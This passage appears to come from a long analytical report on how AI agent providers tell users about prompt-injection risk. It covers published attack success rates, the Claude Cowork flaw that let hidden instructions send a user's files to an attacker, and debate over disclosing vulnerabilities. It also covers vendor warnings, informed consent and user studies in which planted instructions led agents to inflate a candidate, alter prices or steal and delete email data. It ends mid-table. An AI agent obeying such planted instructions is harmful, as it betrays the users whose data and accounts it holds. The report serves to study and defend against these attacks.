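By the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's help page gave a rate below 0.08%, again in an internal test that combined known effective techniques. The page still tells users that the risk "is not zero" and that new attacks that the tests did not cover may appear.

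Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often attacks succeeded in several settings. In a browser, testers made ten attempts in each of 110 environments, and 2.64% of attempts succeeded against the model without added safeguards. None succeeded with "auto mode", which screens both what the agent reads and what it is about to do. When the agent controlled a desktop computer, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. In coding tasks, the strongest attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts with safeguards on. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a marked gain for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 in October.

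The most useful figures on rival companies' models come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. It grew out of public competitions to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI institutes, describe these competitions. Gray Swan picked 1,804 attacks that worked across several models and ran them on newer ones. According to Anthropic's card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

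Anthropic publishes the most, including some of the most alarming numbers. A user who saw Anthropic's 12.80% for coding and no figure from Google might choose the wrong product. That risk is a good reason to require every company to report results from the same test, but not for Anthropic to publish less.

### Why the rates do not form a series

Anthropic changed the test as well as the product over the nine months in which the figures fell from 11.2% to 1.4% to 0.08%, so only some of that 140-fold drop is real improvement.

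Anthropic's original safeguards halved the attack success rate in August 2025 but did little against the stronger attacker used for the November 2025 results. Against that attacker, they reduced the rate only from 13.8% to 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and reported that its largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. In September's coding test, an automated attacker from Gray Swan succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 without added safeguards. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because the attacker practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, which real criminals would rarely get. Still, a user who knew only the 2.68%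 figure would have had little idea how the model fares against a determined attacker.

A benchmark can change while keeping the same name. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card reports 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

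It also matters whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios. With safeguards on, the older coding attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.05% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%). Both numbers are correct, and a company could put either in a headline.

Results also don't carry over from one kind of work to another. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they worked through multi-step tasks on websites. None of the 140 attempts succeeded, though Saban calculates that the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. In a coding test, where the attacks sat in instruction files that the agent loads, the most effective ones worked 100% of the time on Sonnet 4.6 and 79% on GPT-5.4. Saban doesn't rule out hijacking these agents in a browser,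 because automated attackers find wordings that people would not think of, and the study could test only an inexpensive one.

Finally, the model named in the test may not be the one that answers. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving hacking or biology, Anthropic can send it to an older model. In the harder coding test, all the successful attacks on "Fable 5.1" happened when the older model answered, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic is right to report the combined result, because either model may answer a user's request.

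The most useful of these figures to a user would be a rate measured against an adaptive attacker, with the safeguards she will actually have and in the setting where she will use the agent. It would also need a date, because models are replaced quickly. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card in September, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the card for the model's successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A rate for known techniques is better than nothing, but it is close to a best case. Anthropic writes in its own card that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

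### From one attack to a year of use

A success rate is the chance that a single attack works, but an agent with standing access to an inbox may face many attacks. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attack has a 0.08% chance of success, 1,000 attacks have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1.4% per attack, 50 attacks have about a 51% chance. Most people would find these cumulative percentages much more alarming than the per-attack rates, although both describe the same agents.

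The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the attempts are independent, and neither is quite true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack in a Gray Swan test succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some attacks seem to fail on certain tasks however often they are repeated, so the formula overstates the danger of many attempts against the same target. VentureBeat gives a similar example for Opus 4.6 controlling a desktop without safeguards. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, whereas success would have been almost certain if the attempts were independent.

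Other departures from the formula are worse for the user. Attackers reuse whatever works and, as Anthropic points out, can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Someone who finds a wording that nearly always works can use it on everyone until the provider notices. For an email that arrives before then, 0.08% would be far too low.

The bigger gap is the number of attacks a real user faces. At a success rate of 0.08% per attack, a user who faces one attack a month has about a 1% chance of a successful attack in a year, and a user who faces one a day has a 25% chance. At 1.4%, those chances rise to 16% and over 99%. None of the published rates comes with an estimate of how many attacks a user faces, so she can't calculate her own risk from them.

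Providers are well placed to estimate how often their agents are attacked. Anthropic and OpenAI both run automated checks for injected instructions, and they could publish how many they flag per thousand hours of use. The count would omit attacks the checks miss and include some false alarms, but users could tell from even a rough figure whether to expect one attack a day or one a decade.

*Montgomery* suggests that even without n, a rate like 0.08% is not too small to mention, since the chance of brain damage in that case was of the same order. Leaked bank statements are a far lesser harm, but Montgomery faced her risk once, whereas a linked inbox can expose its owner every day. A provider can also predict the total across its users. If ten million users each met a single attack in a year, a rate of 0.08% would mean 8,000 hijacked agents. The provider could be almost certain that some users'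 agents would be hijacked, even though each user's risk would be small.

### The flaw in Claude Cowork

A general warning may not be enough when the provider also knows of a specific flaw that it has left open.

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files in a folder chosen by the user, as a research preview on 12 January 2026. Two days later PromptArmor, a security company, showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork send the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account without the user approving anything.

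Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had found the flaw in Claude's chat service and reported it to Anthropic on 25 October 2025, eleven weeks before Cowork came out. Anthropic at first closed the report as outside the scope of its programme for security flaws. On 30 October it confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed an error in its process. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not repaired it when Cowork came out. After the demonstration, Anthropic told The Register, a technology news site, that it planned to update the virtual machine Cowork runs in.

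At launch, Anthropic warned users about prompt injection and advised them to keep sensitive files, such as financial documents, away from Cowork. One can reasonably argue that this was enough, because a user who followed the advice would have lost nothing important, and knowing about Rehberger's report would not have changed what she needed to do. Software companies also have long lists of open flaws, and a user would probably learn less from the whole list than from one clear sentence.

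A general warning leads people to think that the company has fixed the vulnerabilities it knows about. A surgeon who says that every operation carries some risk of infection has not told the patient that the hospital's steriliser is broken. A broken steriliser makes infection much more likely, and any reasonable patient would want to know about it. Similarly, a user might accept a remote chance that somebody will find a way to steal her files, but refuse if she knew that somebody had already found and published one.

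A specific flaw therefore seems material when it makes the harm noticeably likelier or worse than the general warning suggests, and when it will stay open while the user relies on the agent. A coding error that the provider fixes within a few days of finding it would usually not be material. The Cowork flaw was, because it exposed the files people were giving the agent and Anthropic had known about it for weeks. Users needed one more sentence, saying that a document from someone else could currently make Cowork send away the other files in the folder. They would then have known to keep such documents in a separate folder.

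### Whether disclosure helps attackers

One objection to warning users about a flaw is that criminals can read the warning too. Security researchers address this with an established practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately, the company gets time to fix it, and the details become public after the fix or when a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The delay keeps users uninformed for a while in exchange for a repair.

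Keeping a successful prompt injection secret may do nothing for users. Michael Bargury, a security researcher, argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that blocking one malicious prompt barely protects anyone, because another will appear, often on the same day. He would treat these prompts like malware, which security companies share openly as soon as they find it. He sees the exposure as a trade-off that vendors choose when they decide how much an agent can do. He writes that hiding a risk inherent in the technology "only robs users of informed choice".

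He is right about the weakness as a whole. Every competent attacker already knows that agents can follow hidden instructions, so secrecy would mostly keep users from finding out. It also makes companies' claims harder to check. Saban reviewed six published attack methods and found that for four of them, the researchers had not released the exact wording and the main model they attacked was no longer available.

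The comparison with malware is weaker when applied to publishing every working prompt. Antivirus programs can block a known malicious file by its digital fingerprint, but an attacker can reword a known prompt in a minute. Publishing prompts therefore helps defenders less than publishing malware does, and it gives unskilled criminals something to copy. Bargury himself wants private reports to cover an agent's architecture instead of particular prompts, and he accepts that telling the company helps when a flaw has a fix.

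No one could have made Cowork's model immune to hidden instructions, but Anthropic could have closed the route by which files could be stolen. Private reporting made sense at first. It stopped protecting anyone once Rehberger published his findings, within days of Anthropic turning his report away. By January, attackers could read how the theft worked, while most people trying Cowork had never heard of it.

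Even when a flaw is secret, a company can usually describe the consequence and the precaution without giving the method. A criminal who reads "Do not open other people's documents in this folder until our next update" learns that something is wrong, but not how to exploit it. If even that would reveal too much, the company can switch off the affected feature or postpone the launch until the fix is ready. The need for secrecy doesn't justify signing up new users who don't know the flaw exists.

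## What companies tell users now

Most large companies that offer agents publicly admit that hidden instructions can take over their agents. A user can weigh this warning only if she sees it before she grants access, and it helps her only if it explains the risk to her own inbox, files or money. The companies differ widely on both points.

### Warnings on the settings screen

OpenAI marks some features with an "Elevated Risk" label. It announced the label on 13 February 2026 together with Lockdown Mode, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* explains that labelled features introduce risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". The most common of these is prompt injection. For example, developers can let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go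 online to look up documentation. The settings screen for this access carries the label and explains what changes, what could go wrong and when the access makes sense.

OpenAI's label is well timed, because developers see it while deciding whether to use a feature. They also learn from it that the weakness has no full fix, which is the fact users are least likely to guess. But the label has no levels, so two features can look equally risky even when attacks succeed a hundred times more often on one than on the other. Users also may not get an explanation, since OpenAI writes only that they will "typically" find guidance next to the label, often behind a "Learn more" link.

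OpenAI may also remove a label once it decides that safeguards have "reasonably mitigated" the risk, but the help page gives no success rate that would count as reasonable. The company doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, so a missing label may mean only that OpenAI finds the remaining risk acceptable, not that the feature is immune. Users were supposed to decide for themselves whether to accept that risk.

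In Windows 11, agents such as Copilot Actions can work in the background with the user's apps and files. The feature, which was in preview in late 2025, stays off until someone with administrator rights turns on a setting. Windows then shows a dialog, and PC Gamer reports that the set-up process includes a warning. Microsoft's support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), warns that malicious content in a document can override the agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". Most people would need this explained in plainer terms, such as PC Gamer's example of a downloaded PDF with hidden text in it.

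Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes Microsoft's support page as telling people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". Microsoft has since softened that sentence to a recommendation that they read the information and understand the implications. It no longer tells anyone who doesn't understand to leave the setting off.

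OpenClaw is a free open-source agent that people install on their own computers. In early 2026, its set-up program displayed a warning that a bad prompt could trick the agent into doing unsafe things, and that people who weren't comfortable with basic security shouldn't run it. A company selling subscriptions would probably hesitate to turn customers away so plainly. To continue, users had to confirm that they understood OpenClaw was "powerful and inherently risky". This confirmation concerned only the danger and was separate from accepting terms of service, but it took a single keypress, so it doesn't show that anyone read the warning.

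### Warnings in help pages and blog posts

Anthropic's help page on using Claude in Chrome safely contains much more than any of these screens. It begins with prompt injection, using an example much like the overnight email, and gives an attack success rate. It also explains that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, so anything visible there becomes part of the conversation. It says users should stop the task at once if Claude shows signs of an attack, such as changing the subject, opening unexpected websites or asking for sensitive information. All of this is useful, but users don't have to read a help article before switching on an agent.

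OpenAI splits its advice on dots in a similar way. *ChatGPT*, the contents page for that part of its help centre, lists the privacy, security and safety FAQs for dots and the set-up instructions as separate articles. According to its summary, the FAQs cover what a dot can access, how it protects information and when it needs approval. The set-up article, *Getting started with your dot*, begins with projects a dot could take on, such as updating a presentation or turning an interview into show notes. It adds that users choose what the dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time.

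Xcelcor wrote an article for consumers the day after dots became able to sign in to websites. It opens with the essentials in four short points, which would fit on a set-up screen. They include OpenAI's admission about hidden instructions and the settings to check before approving a login. The full article covers which websites the dot may open, which password manager it can use, what it remembers and whether OpenAI trains models on its work.

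Meta published its account of the risks on the day it launched Muse. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice-president at the company, explains that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack, and that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Sheasha admits that when Meta's own staff first gave the agent access to their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, it "didn't always work out as planned". Meta offers researchers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. The size of the reward suggests that Meta takes even one hijacked inbox seriously, but users can't infer from it how likely a hijacking is. They would also have to find the post, which is on Meta's research blog, takes twenty minutes to read, and soon turns to technical details such as Linux containers and filtered system calls.

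There is a case for keeping detail out of set-up screens. Anthropic's article runs to more than a thousand words, and a user who had to scroll through all of it would probably skip the part that mattered to her. A short warning with a link to the detail avoids this problem, and OpenAI uses this approach for connected apps. In its November 2025 guide to prompt injection, under the heading "Let users decide", OpenAI says that when someone links an app, the company explains what data ChatGPT may access, how it may use that data and what could go wrong, and links to safety advice. Help pages work well for the detail, but a provider that relies on them alone has no grounds for thinking that the user ever saw the warning, or for treating her click as consent to the risk.

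| Notice | Risk named | Number given | Uses advised against | Where it appears | Separate acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Elevated Risk label | Mostly prompt injection | No | No general list; guidance varies by feature | Beside the feature, with a help page behind it | No; the user turns the feature on |
| OpenAI, guide to prompt injection | Hidden instructions that steal data or distort results | No | Very broad instructions, and logged-in access that a task doesn't need | Company website | No; reading it is optional |
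| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome | Prompt injection and data theft; exposure through screenshots | Yes, for one model in internal tests | Financial accounts, legal documents, health information, sensitive work accounts, sites with other people's personal information | Help article | No; reading it is optional |
| Microsoft, Windows agent features | Hidden content that leads to data theft or malware | No | None | Support page, and a dialog when an administrator turns the setting on | No; the administrator turns the setting on |
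| OpenClaw, set-up warning (early 2026) | A bad prompt that triggers unsafe actions | No | Any use by people who aren't comfortable with basic security | During set-up | Yes |

### Advice that rules out ordinary use

Anthropic "strongly" advises against using Claude in Chrome for tasks that involve money, paperwork or work accounts. These include many of the chores that people would most like to hand over to a browser agent.

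Taken literally, the advice also rules out email. The woman who linked her inbox has bank statements, contracts, a medical test result, and messages containing other people's addresses and personal problems in it, so her mail falls under at least four of the five headings on Anthropic's list. But the list doesn't mention email, although the same page uses a malicious email as its example of an attack. A user who checks the list could reasonably conclude either that she can let Claude answer her mail or that she shouldn't.

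The page isn't consistent about money either. Anthropic tells users not to let Claude manage financial accounts, but under the heading "Blocked sites" the page mentions that Claude will open financial sites if the user gives permission. Claude may not enter sensitive data according to one list, but according to another it asks for confirmation first. Perhaps Anthropic wrote these passages at different times. A user can't tell which of them describes the agent she is using.

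The list is defensible as ordinary caution. Medicine leaflets warn against combinations that many patients take without harm, and a company that expects some attacks to succeed should steer people away from the accounts where a successful attack would do the most harm. Claude in Chrome can still compare hotels or fill in a form without touching anything on the list. The advice is also useful to careful users, who can follow Anthropic's suggestion to use a separate browser profile that isn't signed in to bank, medical or government accounts.

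That defence works for individual subscribers but is weaker for the Team and Enterprise plans, which Anthropic sells to employers. Their staff will mostly use the agent at work, yet the page advises against "accessing work accounts with sensitive company data". Administrators can limit Claude to approved websites, and Anthropic recommends this to organisations that handle sensitive data. But an employee who has read only the general advice would still struggle to tell which work tasks she should use the agent for.

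A default setting can also contradict the advice that accompanies it. Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's proposed actions before approving them, especially on new websites. But the newer version of the side panel defaults to "Automatically approve", in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something looks unsafe. A user who wants to follow the recommendation has to find and change the setting. The default may well be safer, since automated screening did well in Anthropic's tests and people tire of approving actions. If Anthropic believes that, it should tell users to rely on the screening and explain what the screening misses.

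OpenAI's warnings about agents and its advertising for them are on separate pages. Its guide warns that an open-ended request, such as one to go through the inbox and do whatever seems necessary, makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. It also tells users to watch the agent while it works on a sensitive site such as a bank. Ten months later, OpenAI introduced dots as agents "built to handle everything" that can work on their own. Customers who use dots as advertised will give broad instructions and won't be watching, contrary to the guide's advice.

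Newer safeguards may have made broad instructions less dangerous. OpenAI's safety page for dots describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts, which the guide doesn't mention. One of the guide's main suggestions is to use the logged-out mode in ChatGPT Atlas, but OpenAI has since retired Atlas, according to its help centre. The guide needs an update that tells users which of the old precautions still matter for a dot.

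The launch page for dots also has a section headed "You're always in control". Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examined the same phrase when OpenAI used it for an earlier agent. The campaign group acknowledged that the agent asked for confirmation before consequential actions. But OpenAI had conceded that working directly with people's data "introduces new risks", and it left users to decide how much data to put at risk. Privacy International also pointed out that OpenAI trained its models on most customers' data by default. It published a guide to opting out, though it thought nobody should need one.

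Microsoft similarly promises that users keep "full control" over agents in Windows. One of its security principles is that users approve every request for their data and every action taken. But the settings include an "Allow always" option, which lets an agent into six folders, including Documents and Pictures, whenever it needs them. Microsoft did improve the default during the preview. At first, turning the feature on gave agents access to all six folders at once. In builds from December 2025, Windows by default asks the user when an agent requests access.

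Buttons for pausing, approving and revoking give a user some control, but only over what she notices. In the overnight email example, the agent did everything else properly, and its user could have stopped it at any time if she had known something was wrong. A promise of constant control therefore conflicts with the warning that a stranger may be giving the agent its orders, and a user who believes the promise has less reason to look for the warning.

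### What the notices leave out

The notices are better at explaining how users can protect themselves than at explaining the other facts a reasonable person would want to know. Companies advise users to limit the agent's access, keep to trusted sites and read each confirmation carefully.

The companies' warnings are weaker on what an attacker could reach. OpenAI's guide, Anthropic's page and Microsoft's page all mention stolen data, but none mentions password resets or explains that information stays leaked. Anthropic's phrase, "outcomes like data exfiltration", sounds technical. Anthropic could add one sentence explaining that it can't get stolen bank statements back.

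Companies also leave out specific unfixed vulnerabilities, though a format for reporting them exists. Microsoft's support page ends with a list of known issues. Windows won't go to sleep while Copilot has an active conversation, a misleading warning may appear at shutdown, and some user profiles remain after an agent has finished with them. Microsoft describes a workaround for the first two and promises a fix for the third. The list includes no security flaws. Microsoft may have had none to report, and it would have good reason to keep the details of a dangerous one private until it had a fix. But the list shows that a provider can describe a fault and a precaution in two lines that any customer can follow. Anthropic could have published a similar entry about the flaw in Claude Cowork.

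### Whether the industry has a norm

The companies name or describe prompt injection, concede that safeguards don't eliminate it, and leave users to decide how much to risk. A large provider that said nothing would now stand out. But the companies don't agree on what to call the danger, where to put the warning or which uses are unsuitable. Only one of the five notices in the table gives a number, and only one asks the user to accept the risk separately.

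Developers publish safety test results even less consistently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, surveyed 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 they gave no information about testing by outsiders. Thirteen agents worked with a high degree of autonomy, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Comet, the Perplexity browser in which Brave had found a prompt injection flaw, was not among the four.

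Those counts describe the end of 2025, before several of the products discussed here existed. They also cover what developers publish, which may differ from what they tell customers. A company could test its agent thoroughly without warning users, or display a prominent warning having tested nothing. Still, a provider that hasn't measured how its agent handles hidden instructions can't tell users much about the risk, and one that keeps its results private is asking users to trust that a mild warning is justified.

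The companies have at least discussed what users need through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* calls security a "shared responsibility" of the developers who build agents, the companies that deploy them, the suppliers of tools, the sites that agents visit and the users. The Forum includes users because, in its view, the damage an agent can do grows with the permissions they grant. The brief therefore stresses giving users the knowledge to manage agents safely and helping them understand the risks of particular uses.

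Users decide how much an agent can reach, but they don't train the model or tune the filters. They can share responsibility for a choice only if someone has explained the risks. The brief leaves open who should explain them. It recommends that each party receive guidance about the parts of the system it controls, which is a sensible test for a consumer notice. Under that test, the notice should include advice about which folders to link but not a description of Linux containers.

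The brief also contains a rule that would make a better warning than most current ones. Security specialists speak of a "lethal trifecta" of abilities: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send messages out. An agent with all three can follow a planted instruction to find the bank statements and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this. For email, the Forum suggests letting the agent read only messages from trusted senders, limiting its access to the inbox, or letting it write only to approved recipients. The last option would have kept the bank statements from going to a new address, though the user would have had to send some replies herself. A set-up screen could offer her that choice in one sentence.

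The Forum's brief raises the possibility that some requests for confirmation, which users may ignore or click through, create an "illusion of oversight". Several of the notices tell users to read confirmations carefully, so if the Forum's concern is justified, those notices rely on a weak safeguard. The brief is only advice, and members can ignore it without breaking any rule.

### Official guidance and binding duties

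Governments have said more about how organisations should run agents than about what they should tell users. Singapore is the main exception. Its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, makes end-user responsibility one of its four main parts. It recommends that organisations tell users what an agent may do, which data it can access and what users are responsible for, and that organisations train employees who work with agents. Like the Forum's brief, the framework is ambiguous, because a company could read "end-user responsibility" as a reason to inform its customers or to blame them.

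British regulators have addressed the subject indirectly. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, reminded organisations in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that they remain responsible for personal data their agents handle. The office describes the report as a look ahead, not formal guidance. In March, the Competition and Markets Authority published advice on consumer law for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. That advice is more useful to someone arguing with a shop's chatbot than to someone deciding whether to link her inbox to her own agent. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the public at the start of the year for information about how to secure agents, but the request places no duty on anyone.

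The binding rules come from data protection law, which is older than AI agents and not specific to them. In the UK and the EU, a company that collects someone's personal data must tell them what it will use the data for, who will receive it, how long it will keep it and what rights they have. The law also requires fairness and transparency in general terms, but it doesn't list known software weaknesses among the things a company must disclose. It is more explicit about breaches that have already happened. If a breach puts people at high risk, the company responsible for the data must normally inform them.

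The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to a duty to warn in advance. Manufacturers of the software it covers will have to tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant security risks. Most of the act applies only from December 2027.

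## Whether users understand the risk

A provider can put a clear warning in the right place and still have a customer who doesn't take it in. People who doubt that anyone gives informed consent to an AI agent can put their case as a short argument:

1. A user gives informed consent only if she understands the risks that matter to her decision.
2. People who switch on agents do not understand those risks.
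3. So their consent is not informed.

The argument works only if "understand" means the same thing in both premises. A user can know that a stranger's email might change what her agent does and still fail to notice when it happens. Her consent depends on what she knew beforehand, but much of the evidence is about whether people notice this kind of interference when it occurs.

### How much a user has to understand

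*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on consent to social robots, makes the usual argument for the first premise. Someone who is told a fact but doesn't absorb it cannot use it to decide, so supplying information is not enough, though people often assume it is.

In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), the bioethicists Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich argue against what they call the standard view, that researchers must disclose certain facts because consent is invalid unless the volunteer understands them. Studies of clinical trials often find that volunteers misunderstand the risks or don't realise that a treatment is experimental. If the standard view is right, many of those volunteers never validly consented.

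Millum and Bromwich argue that a researcher who withholds a fact takes illegitimate control of the volunteer's decision. In their view, poor understanding invalidates consent only when the volunteer doesn't grasp that she is being asked for permission, how to give or refuse it, or what she would be permitting. A researcher who has explained everything properly may therefore sometimes enrol a willing volunteer who hasn't understood all of it.

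If valid consent requires a user to understand only what she is permitting, a provider has to disclose much more than she has to retain. She can forget the attack success rate a minute after reading it and still have given valid consent. Whether she has to understand prompt injection depends on how the permission is described. She could be letting an agent read and answer her mail, in which case hijacking is a risk, like infection after surgery, and the provider only has to tell her about it. Or she could be letting an agent act on an inbox that anyone can write to, in which case she has to understand that strangers can influence what it does.

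The description that includes the strangers seems more accurate, because she is exposed from the time she links the inbox until she unlinks it, even if the agent is never hijacked. At a minimum, she needs to understand that anyone who can get the agent to read their text may be able to use her access against her, and that the provider can't fully prevent this. She doesn't need to know what a token is or be able to tell a malicious email from a genuine one.

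Knowing that hijacking is possible is arguably not enough, because a user could know this and still think it extremely unlikely. Faden and Beauchamp's standard of substantial understanding would probably require some sense of how large the risk is. But without published figures on how many attacks a typical user faces, she can understand only that the risk is real and that she doesn't know its size.

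### An experiment with compromised agents

In *Are You Sure?* (February 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues secretly compromised AI agents and gave them to 303 people. Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as ranking job applicants, comparing transport options or answering email. In the hiring task, invisible text in a CV inflated one candidate's qualifications. In the transport task, a doctored tool description made the agent add $10 to a competitor's price. In the email task, which was close to the case of the bank statements, a message contained instructions to collect personal details from other emails, send them to the attacker, and delete both the request and the reply.

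The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which followed the planted instructions in 98.9% of the researchers' trial runs. That rate is little evidence of how often attacks succeed against current agents, but it meant nearly every participant faced a working attack.

Participants saw one of three warnings. Some got a single disclaimer at the start, much like a cookie banner. Others saw a small reminder beside every reply from the agent. The rest got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious and stayed on screen until they acknowledged it.

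Among participants shown the disclaimer, 8.6% noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it. Participants counted as noticing an attack if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked about "anything unusual or questionable". To count as identifying it, they also had to describe how it worked. Someone who only found the ranking of the job applicants strange would count as noticing the attack but not as identifying it.

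These rates seem to be per task rather than per person. The rate of noticing across all three warnings was 14.1%, but the paper lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, probably because each person had three chances. The common summary that 8.6% of people noticed therefore somewhat understates how many did, though most still did not notice any attack.

Before the tasks, 97.0% of participants said they trusted AI systems to complete tasks accurately. That figure includes everyone who chose "moderately", and it measures trust in agents' accuracy, not their security. About three quarters felt sure they could spot problems in an AI system's work, but the more confident participants noticed them no more often than the rest (8.0% against 8.9%).

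Technical expertise didn't help either. With the disclaimer, IT professionals noticed a problem 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. When a coding agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals in the disclaimer group noticed a problem. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts check the quality of an agent's output but trust the process that produced it. The differences are small and the paper doesn't test their significance, so it is safer to conclude that expertise failed to protect people than that it harmed them.

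The researchers also report that people who found the agent's output inconsistent, or had little trust in it during the task, noticed far more attacks. They treat this as evidence that sceptical people are safer. But participants gave those ratings after each task. Someone who had just noticed something odd would naturally rate the agent lower, so noticing an attack may have caused the distrust.

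### What the experiment shows about consent

A user's failure to notice an attack is weak evidence that they misunderstood the risk. Nobody could have detected the extra $10 without looking up the competitor's price, and the email agent deleted the evidence. A security researcher who understood prompt injection thoroughly might have missed both attacks, and her consent would still have been informed.

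In the experiment, only 24% of participants who got the disclaimer said they had noticed it. They were paid to do someone else's tasks and had none of their own data at stake, so real customers might look more carefully. But most participants were well-educated and used AI often, so a provider that relies on one notice at the start can't assume its customers will be much more attentive.

The stronger warnings worked better. Participants noticed 20.0% of the time with the reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert, and the alert raised correct identification from 2.7% to 17.2%. The alert worked best where the agent's work was easy to check. In a task where the hidden instruction made a cover letter say "Universität" instead of "University", noticing rose from 6.3% to 40%. In the email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%, because participants had to examine the messages to check the agent's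 work. These comparisons rest on few people. The paper's method description gives about 100 participants per group, but its results list 183 in the disclaimer group and 60 in each of the others. With 60 people spread over the tasks, 15% in the email task is about three people.

The researchers had planted the attacks themselves, so they knew when to show the alert. A real product has to detect an attack before it can alert the user, and a provider that can detect an attack can often block it.

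Some warnings made people trust the agent more. Among participants who missed the attacks, those who had seen reminders or alerts often reported larger increases in trust than those who had seen only the disclaimer. One IT professional wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The inference is understandable, because a company that displays warnings may well take more care than one that doesn't, but these participants drew it about an agent that was working against them. A provider that tests its consent screen should ask users what they concluded from the warning as well as whether they saw it.

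### What users know and what they approve

Software developers use agents more than almost anyone. In a study from October, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved. In the interviews, where people had to explain themselves, almost half described partial understanding or none. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". The interviews and the survey used different questions and samples, so the gap doesn't precisely measure overconfidence, but it fits the confidence that Li and colleagues found.

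Still, 58.9% of the developers said they would never grant access to email or other personal information, and 61.7% said the same of sensitive data. They lose little by refusing, since a coding agent rarely needs their mail. Even so, more than half of these experienced users rule out the access that consumer agents request to answer email. That doesn't prove that other users would refuse if they knew as much, but it gives some reason to think that the facts about access are material.

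Some users not covered by the profession's surveys also think carefully about what an agent can access. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed posts by users of OpenClaw. In one group of 2,425 posts, the most common outcome users described was exposure to risk (29.6%). They mostly wrote about the access they had given the agent during setup, and seldom about harm they had suffered. One user had put it on a rented server "to avoid it having access to my files". The second premise is false for these users, although people who post about configuring their agents are hardly typical customers.

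Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied 20 computer science undergraduates who were new to agents. The students used OpenClaw for five tasks, from finding a payment deadline to emailing a professor, and rated it after each. Trust was lowest for the email (3.10 out of 5), the task for which they most wanted the agent to ask first (4.65). Checking which version of an assignment to submit carried higher stakes but worried them less. The researchers attribute this to the fact that other people see an email and nobody can take it back. The students, then, understood the consequences of a mistaken email without any training, but they worried about the agent acting too freely, not about a stranger giving it orders.

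*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on ordinary users. In August, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on every action separately approved those seven 40.3% of the time, although the screen showed a plain description of each one, including any data, recipient or amount involved.

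| Action nobody had asked for | Approved by |
|---|---|
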